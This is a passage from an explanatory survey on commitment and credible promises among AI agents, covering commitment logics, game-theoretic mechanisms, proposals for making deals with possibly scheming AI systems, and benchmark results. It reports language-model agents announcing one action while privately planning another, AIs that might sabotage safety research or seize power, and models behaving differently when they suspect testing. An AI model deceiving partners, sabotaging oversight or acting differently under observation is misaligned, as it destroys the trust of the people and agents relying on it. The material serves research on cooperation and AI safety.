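| Carla doesn't reply | a line between Alex and Baldo | only Alex and Baldo |
| Instead of using the group chat, each pair agrees privately to attend | three lines around an empty triangle | each pair, but not the group |

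Carla won't be at the party in either of the first two cases, but Alex can plan on one fewer guest only if she has refused. The missing triangle represents her silence, with no separate formula for it. The empty triangle in the last case could also represent three banks where each pair has an agreement but the three have no common policy.

In this logic, if a group is jointly committed to something, then it is true. Singh's discharge postulate, by contrast, implies that a debtor is committed only to things that are not yet true. Both rules are reasonable, because Singh's formula describes a debt that is still outstanding, while the joint commitment describes an arrangement that the group has already put in place. The first rule means that the basic logic cannot represent agents who are committed but don't perform. Cignarale and Rincon Galeana assume that agents are faithful and leave unfaithful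 ones to later work, although a second version of the logic lets agents make new commitments and change old ones.

### What can agents still do once bound?

Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman developed alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL, to describe what agents can force to happen. In each state of a model, every agent chooses an action, and the actions together determine the next state. The formula ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩X φ means that the agents in group *A* have strategies that make φ true in the next state, whatever the other agents do. ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩G φ means that they can keep φ true forever.

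In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, Row and Column together can ensure that each gets 3. Row alone can't, because Column might defect. But Row alone can ensure a payoff of at least 1 by defecting, so the secured payoff describes what a player has the ability to ensure alone.

ATL lets agents change their minds. In *Alternating-time Temporal Logics with Irrevocable Strategies*, Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga illustrate this with one agent, *a*, and one resource. The proposition *p* means that *a* controls the resource.

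| State | Does *a* control the resource? | What *a* can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | wait, and stay in state 1, or take the resource, and go to state 2 |
| 2 | yes | only move on to state 3 |
| 3 | no | only stay in state 3 |

The agent starts in state 1 and would like to have the resource available whenever it needs it. The natural formula for this is

⟨⟨*a*⟩⟩G ⟨⟨*a*⟩⟩X *p*,

which means that *a* has a strategy that guarantees that, at every future time, *a* will be able to control the resource at the next step. In ATL, the formula is true. The strategy is to wait forever. The agent then stays in state 1, where it could always take the resource. But it can keep this access only by never using it, since taking the resource once leads to state 3, from which there is no way back.

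The formula is true because each ⟨⟨*a*⟩⟩ lets the agent choose a new strategy. At the outer one, *a* chooses "wait forever", but at the inner one, *a* could drop that strategy and take the resource. Ågotnes and colleagues propose a version of the logic in which strategies are irrevocable, which is the hard commitment described in the first section. When an agent adopts a strategy, every action that the strategy doesn't prescribe is deleted from the model, and the rest of the formula is evaluated in the reduced model.

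The formula is now false. If *a* commits to waiting, the action of taking the resource disappears, so *a* can't obtain it at the next step. If *a* commits to taking it, *a* controls it in state 2 and never again.

Irrevocable strategies also make memory important, although it makes no difference in ATL itself. Suppose *a* wants to wait once and then take the resource. A strategy without memory assigns one action to each state, so an agent bound to one must either wait in state 1 every time or take the resource immediately. An agent whose strategy can depend on the past can commit to waiting the first time and taking the resource the second time.

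After a group commits, its members have no choices left, and if everybody commits, only one future remains. The truth of a formula therefore depends on the commitments already in force. Suppose two actions lead to situations that are alike in every respect. A modeller can draw these as one state or as two identical states without changing the truth of any ATL formula. Oddly, with irrevocable strategies the truth values may differ, because an agent can commit to behaving differently in the two copies.

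Binding also affects how hard it is to check a formula against a given model. Ågotnes and colleagues proved that this is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can verify quickly. As an upper limit, they showed that a computer could do the check efficiently if it had a fast way to solve problems of that kind. They later issued a correction saying that these results hold only for formulas in which "not" applies only to basic facts, so they don't cover a statement such as "*a* has no strategy for keeping access to the resource".

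### Committing and releasing in the same formula

Agents cannot be released from irrevocable strategies. Troquard and Walther, in *ATL with contexts*, study a logic with separate operators for committing agents to strategies and for releasing them. The strategies in force at any point are the "context", and a formula is true or false relative to it.

This logic can express both readings of the resource example. If the inner part of the formula lets *a* choose a new strategy, the new strategy replaces the old one and the formula is true, as in ATL. If the inner part only describes what will happen under the strategies already in force, the formula is false.

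Contexts also show how one agent's commitment affects what another can achieve. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Column alone can't ensure that each player gets 3. If Row commits to cooperating, Column can ensure this by cooperating too. If Row is then released, Column loses that ability. So a promise from Row can be described as an ability that Column has for as long as the promise lasts.

This flexibility has a drawback. Troquard and Walther prove that if systems may have infinitely many states and actions, no method can tell, for every formula, whether some system of agents could make it true. Such a method would let a designer find out whether a set of requirements can be met before building anything. A formula can still be checked against a particular finite system. For finite systems, Troquard and Walther also translate part of the logic into an older one, in which formulas refer to strategies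 by name and for which such a method is known.

### Why would the debtor perform?

Once Row commits to cooperating, Column can bring about payoffs of 3 for each of them, but can also take 5 and leave Row with 0. The logic of strategy contexts represents both abilities in the same way. It doesn't include payoffs, so it can't be used to work out which ability Column will use or whether Row should have made the commitment.

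Models with irrevocable strategies assume that the agent will perform, because they no longer contain any other action. In the logics of debtors and creditors, the debtor remains free not to perform, and its reasons for performing come from outside the logic. Singh leaves those reasons to the marketplace or organisation where the agents interact, and thinks it a mistake to build agents that cannot break their commitments. Verdicchio and Colombetti explicitly set aside reputation and sanctions. Bergstra and Burgess say that trust and reputation back a promise, so people who see a promiser fail will believe its next promise less. They don't calculate whether this is enough to make the promiser perform.

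Suppose Row has promised to cooperate if Column does, Column has moved first and cooperated, and Row faces a penalty of *k* for breaking the promise. Row's commitment is detached, and the logic correctly represents Row as owing cooperation. This representation is the same whether *k* is 0 or 3, although a selfish Row with no other motive for keeping its word would defect if *k* were 0 and cooperate if it were 3. Similarly, the airline with 120 passengers overbooks because paying off a few people costs less on average than flying with empty seats, but neither cost appears in C(*r*, *u*).

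## What could make an AI agent's promise credible?

An airline compensates passengers it bumps from a flight because it has money, a reputation to protect and legal liability. A software agent may have none of these. Its owner can delete it after one transaction or start a thousand copies, and the people who deal with it may not know who the owner is. But people can also inspect, copy and rerun software, so an agent may be able to make some credible promises that a person couldn't.

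### Why commitment counts as a separate capability

Cooperative AI is the study of how AI can help people and machines improve their joint welfare. Dafoe and colleagues divide the capabilities it requires into understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions such as norms and legal systems. Understanding and communication address failures caused by poor information. Commitment is separate because agents with perfect information can still fail to cooperate, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Poor information and lack of commitment often occur together, and solving one can make the other matter less. For example, a buyer who can inspect the goods has less need for a guarantee.

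Dafoe and colleagues describe four kinds of commitment device that depend on social infrastructure: reputation, delegation to a trusted third party, contracts, and secure hardware. Reputation works as collateral that an agent loses if it cheats.

In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) argue that giving every agent nearly the right goals would not remove the need for such devices. In their example, two AI agents each provide half of a service and choose its quality, from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its worse half. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service, plus 4 if its own half is the worse one, or plus 2 if the halves are equal. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but either could get 10 by choosing 6. Whenever both choose the same quality above 0, either can gain by going one lower, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0 and get 2. With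 finer steps in quality, a much smaller bonus has the same effect.

AI agents also have options that would be far-fetched for people. Two agents could give up strategies in turn, as in the games with several rounds of commitments, by installing code that each can check. An agent might also behave well because it can't tell whether it is in a test. Suppose one agent can send another $10, which triples on the way, and the recipient can return part of the $30. A selfish recipient would return nothing, unless it thought it might be in a simulation that the sender is running to decide whether to send the money. Philosophers disagree about how likely the recipient should think this is.

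*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* puts more weight on the harm that commitment can do. Dafoe and colleagues had already warned about coercion, but the later report also recommends favouring infrastructure that helps promises more than threats, such as reputation. An agent can build a reputation for carrying out threats only if it carries them out at a loss to itself and escapes punishment afterwards. The report also points out that an AI system can commit to erasing private information, which a person can't do because people can't forget at will.

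### Where credibility could come from

An agent can show the other side the program that will carry out its promise, as in program equilibrium. The other side then has to understand the program and be sure that this same program, unaltered, will make the decision.

Even ordinary code is hard to understand. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a tournament in which programs received each other's source code, and the top three ignored it and played at random. Trained AI models are even harder to understand, because their weights are long lists of numbers that don't explicitly describe a strategy. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* therefore considers source-code transparency less compatible with recent advances in AI.

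Glass proposes that agents publish their strategies in plain language and that a language model interpret them. A strategy can then be recognized even if it is reworded, but the interpreter can misread a cooperative agent as hostile. That is a serious mistake in Glass's game, where one player either splits an endowment with the other or keeps it all. With an endowment of 60, a player gains about five times as much from receiving a share as it loses by giving one. In the game, the interpreter also carries out the published strategy. Elsewhere, an agent can publish one strategy and follow another unless something makes it follow the published one.

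A deployer can also show one model and run another, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists as a reason to monitor deployers as well as agents. Cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular output would help. But the proof would have to cover what the agent does when it carries out the promise, or the deployer could use the trustworthy model to negotiate and then switch to another.

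It is easier to verify that an agent can't do one particular thing than to verify everything it might do. For example, an agent that has promised not to spend a fund could have no access to it. This safeguard fails if someone can bypass the restriction, or if the owner can spend the money directly or through a second agent.

With escrow, nobody has to inspect the agent's internal workings. The owner deposits money with a third party or in a smart contract, a program that holds funds and releases them under fixed rules. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, the deposit, like the penalty *k*, has to be worth more than 2 to its owner. Somebody also has to establish whether the agent kept its promise. A smart contract can register a digital payment, but to determine whether a parcel was delivered, it depends on a report, which may be mistaken or dishonest. Dafoe and colleagues suggest tamper-proof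 sensor recordings as evidence in one such case, accidents between autonomous vehicles.

Legal liability has to fall on the deployer if the agent itself owns nothing. This requires rules that assign liability and a way to trace an agent to its deployer. If victims can trace only half of all broken promises to a deployer, damages in the running example have to exceed 4 instead of 2 to deter cheating. If the deployer is a shell company with no assets, no award is large enough to deter it.

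Reputation can work without a court, but it requires a lasting identity. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* recommends unique identifiers for agents, since otherwise a cheat can delete itself and return under a new name. One remedy is to charge a fee *f* for each new name. Suppose agents play the running game repeatedly with changing partners, each round leads to another with probability δ, and everyone cooperates with agents whose names have no record of cheating. An agent that cheats gains 2 now but must pay *f* if there is another round, so cheating brings no net gain when *f* is at least 2/δ. At δ = 0.8, the minimum fee is 2.5. An honest newcomer pays it once and expects to gain 10 in total compared with mutual defection, so the fee need not keep honest agents out.

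The credibility of a promise also depends on what the agent's name refers to. If every copy of an agent has its own name, the owner can sacrifice one copy's reputation for a large enough gain. If all copies share a name, one copy's mistake damages the reputation of them all. And if the developer updates the model without changing the name, the agent's record comes from a model that is no longer running.

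### When people delegate to an AI that can only cooperate

Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, study how restricting AI agents' actions would affect a whole population. In their model, randomly paired people play a Prisoner's Dilemma once, through AI agents. Each person first chooses either a "moral AI", which can only cooperate, or an unrestricted AI, which does whatever its user wants. They see each other's choice before they play.

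In this model, selfish people defect even against the moral AI. Others are conditional cooperators, who get an extra benefit *b* from mutual cooperation. With the payoffs of the running example and *b* = 3, mutual cooperation gives them 6, more than the 5 they would get by exploiting a cooperator. Nobody can see which type a person is.

Let *x* be the share of conditional cooperators. Without AI, a conditional cooperator who expects the others of the same type to cooperate gets 6*x* from cooperating and 1 + 4*x* from defecting. So conditional cooperators can cooperate only if *x* is at least 1/2, and below that everyone defects.

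Now suppose the moral AI is available and nobody uses it yet. A conditional cooperator who adopts it gets 6 instead of 1 when meeting another conditional cooperator, who sees the restriction and cooperates. Against a selfish person, the adopter gets 0 instead of 1. Adopting is worthwhile if 5*x* > 1 − *x*, that is, if *x* is above 1/6. Between 1/6 and 1/2, the moral AI therefore starts cooperation among people who would otherwise all defect. In general, the lower threshold is

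(*P* − *S*)/(*R* + *b* − *S*),

where *R* is the payoff from mutual cooperation, *P* the payoff from mutual defection, and *S* the payoff from cooperating with a defector.

Some conditional cooperators don't adopt the moral AI, because with an unrestricted AI they can still cooperate with adopters and avoid exploitation by everyone else. The table shows the equilibrium at several values of *x*, with payoffs that exclude the extra benefit *b*.

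| Conditional cooperators in the population | Share of them using the moral AI | Their average material payoff | Material payoff of selfish people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 25% | 40% | 1.02 | 1.40 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 1/6 | none | 1 | 1 |

When 40% of people are conditional cooperators, both groups earn more than the 1 that everyone got without the AI. But selfish people gain more, because they can exploit anyone whose AI has to cooperate. Ao and Wu assume that the type with the higher material payoff gradually spreads. The share of conditional cooperators therefore falls towards 1/6 and use of the moral AI falls to zero, which is the erosion in the paper's title. Without the AI, both types would have earned the same and the share would have stayed at 40%. The population ends up with no cooperation, as before the AI, and fewer people who would like to cooperate.

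Making the restriction harder to see limits the erosion. If people observe each other's AI only half the time, the moral AI is worth adopting only when *x* is above 1/3, so the decline stops there. A restriction that sometimes fails has the opposite effect. If users can bypass it 20% of the time, the threshold falls to 1/7, because other conditional cooperators still respond to the visible restriction while the user can occasionally defect.

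The erosion happens only if the moral AI has to play against everyone. If people can refuse to play, there is an equilibrium in which everyone, including selfish people, adopts the moral AI and refuses to play with anyone who hasn't. Everyone then gets 3, and neither type spreads at the other's expense. Other equilibria still favour selfish people. An AI that cooperated only with similarly restricted AIs, like the flexible lawyers in the divorce example, should also prevent the exploitation, but Ao and Wu don't include one.

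Either remedy requires people to recognise the restriction. Ao and Wu point to the Agent2Agent Protocol, an emerging standard under which an agent presents an "Agent Card" listing its identity, provider, version and capabilities. The card doesn't certify what the agent is unable to do.

### Promises between people and AI systems

Some researchers want developers to make deals with AI systems that may have goals of their own. In the basic deal that Nardo (2025) describes in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, the AI is safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028. People compensate it later if they can verify that it kept its side and that it would spend the payment acceptably. The AI faces the same problem as the farmer who helps first in Hume's example.

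A developer could offer money, computing power or a stake in the company. But it has no authority to promise resources that belong to governments or future generations, as *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* points out. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* concludes that people would have to offer more generous terms if the AI doubted it would be paid. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of seizing resources worth 100 and values resources in proportion to their amount. It would accept a guaranteed payment of just over 10 instead, but it would want over 20 if it thought it had only a 50% chance of being paid.

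Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to prefer, for example, a certain $40 to an even chance of $100. An AI that values resources by their square root has this preference. In the same situation, it would accept just over 1 if payment were certain, or just over 4 if it thought payment was only 50% likely. These payments are much smaller, but the same doubt now quadruples the amount the AI requires instead of doubling it.

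**How could a model check an offer?** Developers choose what a model learns in training and can control what it sees afterwards. They also routinely test models in invented situations, so a model may reasonably suspect that an offer is another test. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) suggests that a company reserve a pair of markers, called honesty tags, for statements it guarantees are not deliberate lies. The company would filter the tags out of users' messages, train models to recognise them, log every use and publish a compliance report each quarter. It would also promise not to make false offers of cooperation to models that don't know about the policy.

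The policy restricts safety research, which relies on seeing how models behave when they believe a false story. Forethought therefore makes an exception for models that have to withstand any input, though the company would try to teach these models that the tags may not be reliable for them. A model could also suspect that the policy itself is fake. To address this, Forethought proposes a long public record, including internal documents in the training data, that would be hard to forge.

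*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* is more optimistic about models that do AI research inside a company. Such a model needs accurate knowledge of the field to be useful, so it should be able to judge how hard it would be to fake the evidence for an offer. That makes an offer credible only if convincing fakes are hard to make. The post acknowledges that developers can already implant plausible false beliefs reasonably well by training models on invented documents, and suggests considering a halt to some research of this kind.

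**What would bind the developer?** Forethought notes that no law protects AI systems from fraud, so its draft relies on publicity and whistleblower protection. Even money already paid may not be safe, because an AI with the password to a bank account has no legal claim to what's in it. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore favours quick, irreversible payments for things people can check immediately. For example, a retired model could point out where its copies had secretly sabotaged safety research. Such a trade needs much less trust than a promise to pay years later, but it can't secure good behaviour over the long term.

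In November 2025, the AI developer Anthropic pledged to preserve the weights of all its publicly released Claude models for at least the company's lifetime, as quoted in Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation*. Anthropic also interviewed Claude Sonnet 3.6 before retiring it. The model asked for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to particular models, and the company responded with a standard protocol and a pilot support page. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic decided to keep Opus 3 available, but The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* notes that the company has not promised to do the same for future models or to follow a model's preferences in every case.

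These pledges don't depend on what the models do, so they are not deals. They may still help make later deals credible by giving the company a record of keeping its word. So far, though, that record mostly covers promises that required little sacrifice, so it is weaker evidence of what the company would do if a promise required a large one.

*A Very Simple Model of AI Dealmaking* suggests that a deal with an AI could work partly through norms. An AI trained to be honest and keep promises would have another reason not to defy people if defying them also broke an agreement. But it is unclear who has agreed. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* asks whether a deal with one chat instance binds other instances, which may know nothing about it.

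*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* argues that simple deals require less of the AI. It only has to behave better when people offer it a deal, and to respond to whether they seem likely to keep their side of it. That could be enough for people to buy evidence or work they can check. A promise never to seize power is much harder to buy, because people may be unable to tell whether the AI is keeping it until it is too late to withhold payment.

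## Do AI agents cooperate more when they can commit?

In most experiments so far, AI agents have cooperated more when something enforced their promises. Without enforcement, whether they keep a promise depends on the model and the game. Most of these experiments use large language models and usually tell each model to maximise its own score. A broken promise is therefore better evidence of how a model pursues a selfish goal than of how it would treat someone it had been told to help.

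### Promises that nothing enforces

In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. Each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others, and then chose what to do. Agents faced no penalty for breaking their word, but the others found out before the next round. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

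One of the games, the Diner's Dilemma, is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which five people split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 to the person who eats it and adds 8 to the bill, while a cheap dish is worth 5 and adds 2. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each gets 3, and if everyone orders the expensive one, each gets 2. But a diner who switches to the expensive dish gets 5 more in value and pays only 1.2 more, so it is the better choice for each diner whatever the others order.

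GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its promises in the Diner's Dilemma but only 15% in the Weakest Link, where everyone's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in the Weakest Link but 62% in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where somebody has to make a sacrifice or everyone loses. Llama 4 Maverick's rate of broken promises ranged from 10% in a game about overfishing to 99% in a game about whether to visit a bar that may be crowded.

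The difference between the Diner's Dilemma and the Weakest Link fits Farrell and Rabin's account of cheap talk. A promise to make an effort in the Weakest Link is self-committing, because each player does best by making the effort if everyone else does, but a promise to order the cheap dish in the Diner's Dilemma is not.

In the games where agents broke the most promises, more than 90% of the time they had already privately planned a different action from the one they went on to announce. But the instructions had separate questions for the intended action and the intended announcement, which may have suggested to the models that the two could differ.

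Agents can also keep their word without cooperating. When a Claude agent joined a group of GPT-5.2 agents in the Diner's Dilemma, about nine in ten agents at first promised to order the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they all said they would order the expensive dish and did. Their ratings of each other's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to about 4 out of 5, but each agent's payoff was still 2. In groups of Llama agents, the agents said they would order the expensive dish but nearly always ordered the cheap one, and each got a payoff of 2.99.

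Llama did badly in mixed groups because it tended to order the cheap dish when the others promised to, and the others then ordered the expensive one. A single Llama agent averaged 0.82 among four GPT-5.2 agents, who got 2.37 each, and 0.02 among four Claude agents, who got 2.62 each. It did even worse when it spoke last, after hearing everyone else's promises. These gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten, although Llama could see that the others had broken their promises.

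Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in single plays of the same games. The researchers chose the promises and told each model what it had supposedly announced. The models broke these promises in 56.6% of cases, from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash.

These percentages are hard to read as measures of dishonesty because the scenarios covered every possible announcement. In the Diner's Dilemma, a player who ignored its announcement and always ordered the expensive dish would "break its promise" in half of the scenarios, those where it had supposedly announced the cheap dish. It is more informative to look at who would gain from a broken promise. When models could gain by breaking a promise without hurting the group, they did so 73% of the time, compared with 38% when their gain would hurt the group. The models may be reluctant to harm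 others, although the two kinds of opportunity arise mostly in different games.

Most models rarely acknowledged in their explanations that they were breaking a promise. This is only weak evidence that they hadn't noticed, because the instructions asked only for brief reasoning. The models also hadn't made these promises themselves, which may matter.

### Four mechanisms on the same games

CoopEval, the benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, measures how much agents cooperate with no mechanism and with four that earlier sections described: repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts. The agents play four games. One is a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 to a lone defector and 0 to the other player. The other three are:

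- **Public Goods.** Three players each have one unit, which they can keep or put in a pot. The pot grows by half, and all three share it equally.
- **Traveler's Dilemma.** Two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus $2, and the other gets the lower price minus $2. Each wants to undercut the other, which drives both down to $2.
- **Trust.** An investor decides whether to put more money into a business, and the owner decides whether to share the returns. The owner does better by keeping them, so the investor holds back.

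The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasons before it answers. Tewolde and colleagues ran every combination of models three times in each game under each mechanism, collecting more than 50,000 decisions. They left out the games' names and gave the actions neutral labels so the models would be less likely to repeat textbook answers.

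Under repetition, the same agents met again with probability 0.8 and saw what had happened in the last three rounds. Under reputation, agents changed partners every round and saw their new partner's recent record. Under mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a mediator or a contract, and all agents then voted for the proposals they approved of. The winning proposal applied to the game, but agents could still decline to delegate to the mediator or to sign the contract.

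The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what agents get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after simulated selection, described below.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
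| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The models and their instructions to maximise their own points were the same throughout, so the mechanisms produced these differences. Only GPT-4o often cooperated without a mechanism. It cooperated about half the time in every game except Public Goods, and its average payoff of −0.13 was the lowest of any model.

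### Why some mechanisms worked better

In theory, all four mechanisms can support full cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if every player prefers some outcome to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, each mechanism has a subgame perfect equilibrium that produces that outcome. For repetition and reputation, this holds only if another round is likely enough. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, both players prefer mutual cooperation to the equilibrium of mutual defection.

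The proof uses the same kind of threat for each mechanism. The players follow a plan that leads to the better outcome, and if anyone departs from it, they all return to the original equilibrium. With a contract, for example, the plan specifies which contract to propose, vote for and sign. If someone proposes a different one, everyone rejects it and defects. The theorem doesn't rule out the equilibrium in which everyone defects.

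The theorem doesn't specify how confident a player must be that the others will follow the plan, which probably explains much of the ranking. A contract can remove the need for this confidence by making a lone defector pay the other player enough that cooperation becomes dominant. Under such contracts, the models needed less complex reasoning to choose an action than under any other mechanism.

A mediator also makes delegating safe if it defects on behalf of anyone who delegates alone. But GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator that had won the vote. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as the dominant strategy but still randomised its choice to "stay unpredictable". With mediators, it averaged 0.24, while Claude and both versions of Gemini averaged between 0.85 and 0.87.

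Under repetition, an agent has to trust one partner whose behaviour it can observe, while under reputation it has to trust strangers and expect future strangers to reward it for cooperating now. In 58% of their explanations under reputation, the models mentioned uncertainty about what others would do. All but the two Gemini models defected between 50% and 100% of the time in the first round of Public Goods and the Traveler's Dilemma.

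The models also gave others little reason to build a good record. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected, as a reputation system requires, but they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Partners lacked a record only in the first round, so this difference may partly reflect a general decline in cooperation over time.

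The models cooperated less when they could see the records of a partner's past partners, perhaps because they handled long histories poorly. In theory, this information should help, because it lets an agent distinguish a partner who cheated from one who punished a cheat. CoopEval's reputation mechanism also lacks the public promises of Krellner and Han's model, so it records every defection, whether or not the defection broke an agreement.

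One good proposal was often enough for mediators and contracts to work. In most games, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time. In Public Goods, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made cooperation at least weakly dominant, meaning never worse than defecting and sometimes better. In Trust, the rate was 50% to 67% for every model except Claude, which reached 83%.

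Contracts also shifted payoffs from some models to others. The non-reasoning version of Gemini averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned had everyone cooperated. Claude averaged only 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice". Contracts may be too complicated for weaker models. In a Stag Hunt, where agents need no enforcement to cooperate, contracts were the only mechanism under which GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B still had trouble reaching the better equilibrium.

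### What selection for higher payoffs did

People may replace AI agents that earn little with agents that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this by starting with equal numbers of each model and repeatedly increasing the share of the models that earned more. Without a mechanism, this nearly eliminated the little cooperation there was, because the models that cooperated earned less than those that exploited them.

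With repetition, mediators or contracts, selection instead raised cooperation almost to its maximum. The models that defected or chose at random now earned less, so they became rarer. In Public Goods with contracts, for example, Qwen3-30B started with the second-highest payoff and ended with the second-lowest, presumably because the models it had profited from were disappearing.

The result for repetition is the most surprising, because nothing binds the agents. It suggests that the gap between 0.59 and 0.80 comes from models that play repeated games badly, and that better players may need less enforcement if they expect to meet again. But the simulation only reweighted payoffs the researchers had already measured, so the models didn't learn anything new, such as how to exploit a mechanism. A population of constant defectors would also have stayed that way.

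### Contracts that agents negotiate

CoopEval's contracts change the payoffs of a game with a single move. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) studied promises that agents have to keep over many moves. In their game, CT-Bench, two agents, Red and Blue, cross a four-by-four board whose squares are mostly red or blue. To move to a square, an agent has to give up a chip of the same colour. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones. Each also has two green chips, because the start and goal squares are green. An agent that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left, and one that doesn't gets nothing.

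In the main version, the agents can't swap chips and can only promise to pay for each other's later moves. An agent that no longer needs help may then refuse to pay. The table's columns on finishing cover all 80 boards, including some that both agents could cross without help.

| Model | Promises broken, no contract | Both finished, no contract | Both finished, coded contract | Both finished, natural-language contract |
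|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 82% | 86% | 65% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13% | 95% | 94% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 43% | 76% | 55% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 44% | 80% | 65% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53% | 71% | 69% | 65% |
| Qwen3-30B | 94% | 26% | 68% | 29% |

Some of the broken promises were mistakes, because the count includes cases where the player had run out of the right chips.

Before moving, the agents could negotiate a contract about which squares each would provide chips for. In the coded version, another language model turned their agreement into a list of squares, both agents approved it, and the game transferred the chips automatically. In the natural-language version, the negotiation itself served as the record of the agreement, and a judge model read it before every move to decide whether the contract covered that move.

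Coded contracts helped most where agents had often failed without them. GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models improved greatly, while both Llama models stayed about the same. On boards where each agent needed the other, both agents finished 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with a coded contract, and 46% with a natural-language one.

The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, an average of 1.3 per player. Each player needed help with two, so most pairs still had to make further deals during the game. They proposed 1.4 such deals per game and accepted 0.7 with natural-language contracts, and proposed 3.0 and accepted 1.4 with coded ones. When agents turned down a deal, they gave their existing contract as the reason 94% of the time with natural-language contracts and 74% of the time with coded ones.

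Wyse and colleagues conclude that natural-language contracts made the agents rely too heavily on what they had already agreed. The format may have contributed, since it is easier to see what is missing from a list of squares than from a long conversation. Mistaken approvals by the judge are unlikely to have caused the problem, because only three of its 1,155 approvals were wrong.

### Did contracts change the agents or only bind them?

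A contract might help because it enforces promises or because negotiating it makes the agents plan ahead. Another version of CT-Bench helps to separate these effects by having the agents swap chips on the spot, so neither has to rely on a promise. Coded contracts raised the share of games in which both agents finished, from 65% to 71% in that version and from 60% to 79% when agents depended on promises. Planning may account for some of the gain, but most of it seems to come from enforcement.

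The contracts didn't make agents more trustworthy in general. Averaged over the six models, agents broke 32% of their unenforced promises without a contract, 29% alongside a coded contract, and 33% alongside a natural-language one. Qwen3-30B broke 94% with or without a coded contract. Agents made 38% fewer unenforced promises under coded contracts, so they depended less on each other's honesty.

Wyse and colleagues also tried contracts in which agents promised each other points for reaching the goal. These gave an agent a reason to help its partner finish but didn't enforce specific chip payments. On boards where one agent controlled the last squares before the goal, that agent broke 21% of its promises there, compared with 30% without a contract. Across all boards, both agents finished 62% of the time, barely more than the 60% without a contract.

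On half of the boards, Red could reach the goal alone and Blue couldn't. On these boards, coded contracts raised Blue's average score by 68% and made no significant difference to Red's. The scoring helps explain this. A player that takes the shortest route using its own chips uses six of its sixteen and scores 70, which is 20 points for reaching the goal plus 5 for each of the ten chips left. If Red agrees to supply the chips for two of Blue's moves and Blue does the same for Red, Red still uses six chips and scores 70, while Blue goes from 0 to as much as 70. The agents chose an equal split of squares in 49% of these contracts, which gave Blue nearly all of the benefit.

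Red could have asked for more, but the models may not have noticed the opportunity. They bargained harder over points, and in 39% of the points contracts on these boards, only one player would receive anything from the other for finishing. In a separate test with GPT-4.1, Red negotiated an average advantage of 12.9 points when the agents could see each other's position and chips, compared with 5.1 when they couldn't.

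Every model except GPT-4.1 played each board only once under each condition, so the averages are more reliable than the results for single boards. Each model also played only against a copy of itself, so the results don't show how an agent that almost always keeps its promises would do against one that almost never does, which is when a contract would matter most.

### Learning when to commit

The language models in these experiments were trained on text about contracts and promises. Zhu and colleagues used agents that started with no knowledge and had to learn to commit by trial and error. In each round, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees the others' proposals, and decides whether to commit to the whole set. The environment carries out the proposals if all the agents commit; otherwise, each agent chooses its action freely.

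Each agent learns what to propose, when to commit, and what to do if there is no agreement. Most learning methods treat the other agents as part of the environment. With Zhu and colleagues' method, an agent estimates how changing its proposal would affect the others' willingness to commit, and it adjusts the proposal to raise its own long-term payoff. In one version, training also penalizes the agent for proposals that would leave anyone worse off than they would be with no agreement. The penalty helps the agents find good agreements, but it means they no longer learn from their own payoffs alone.

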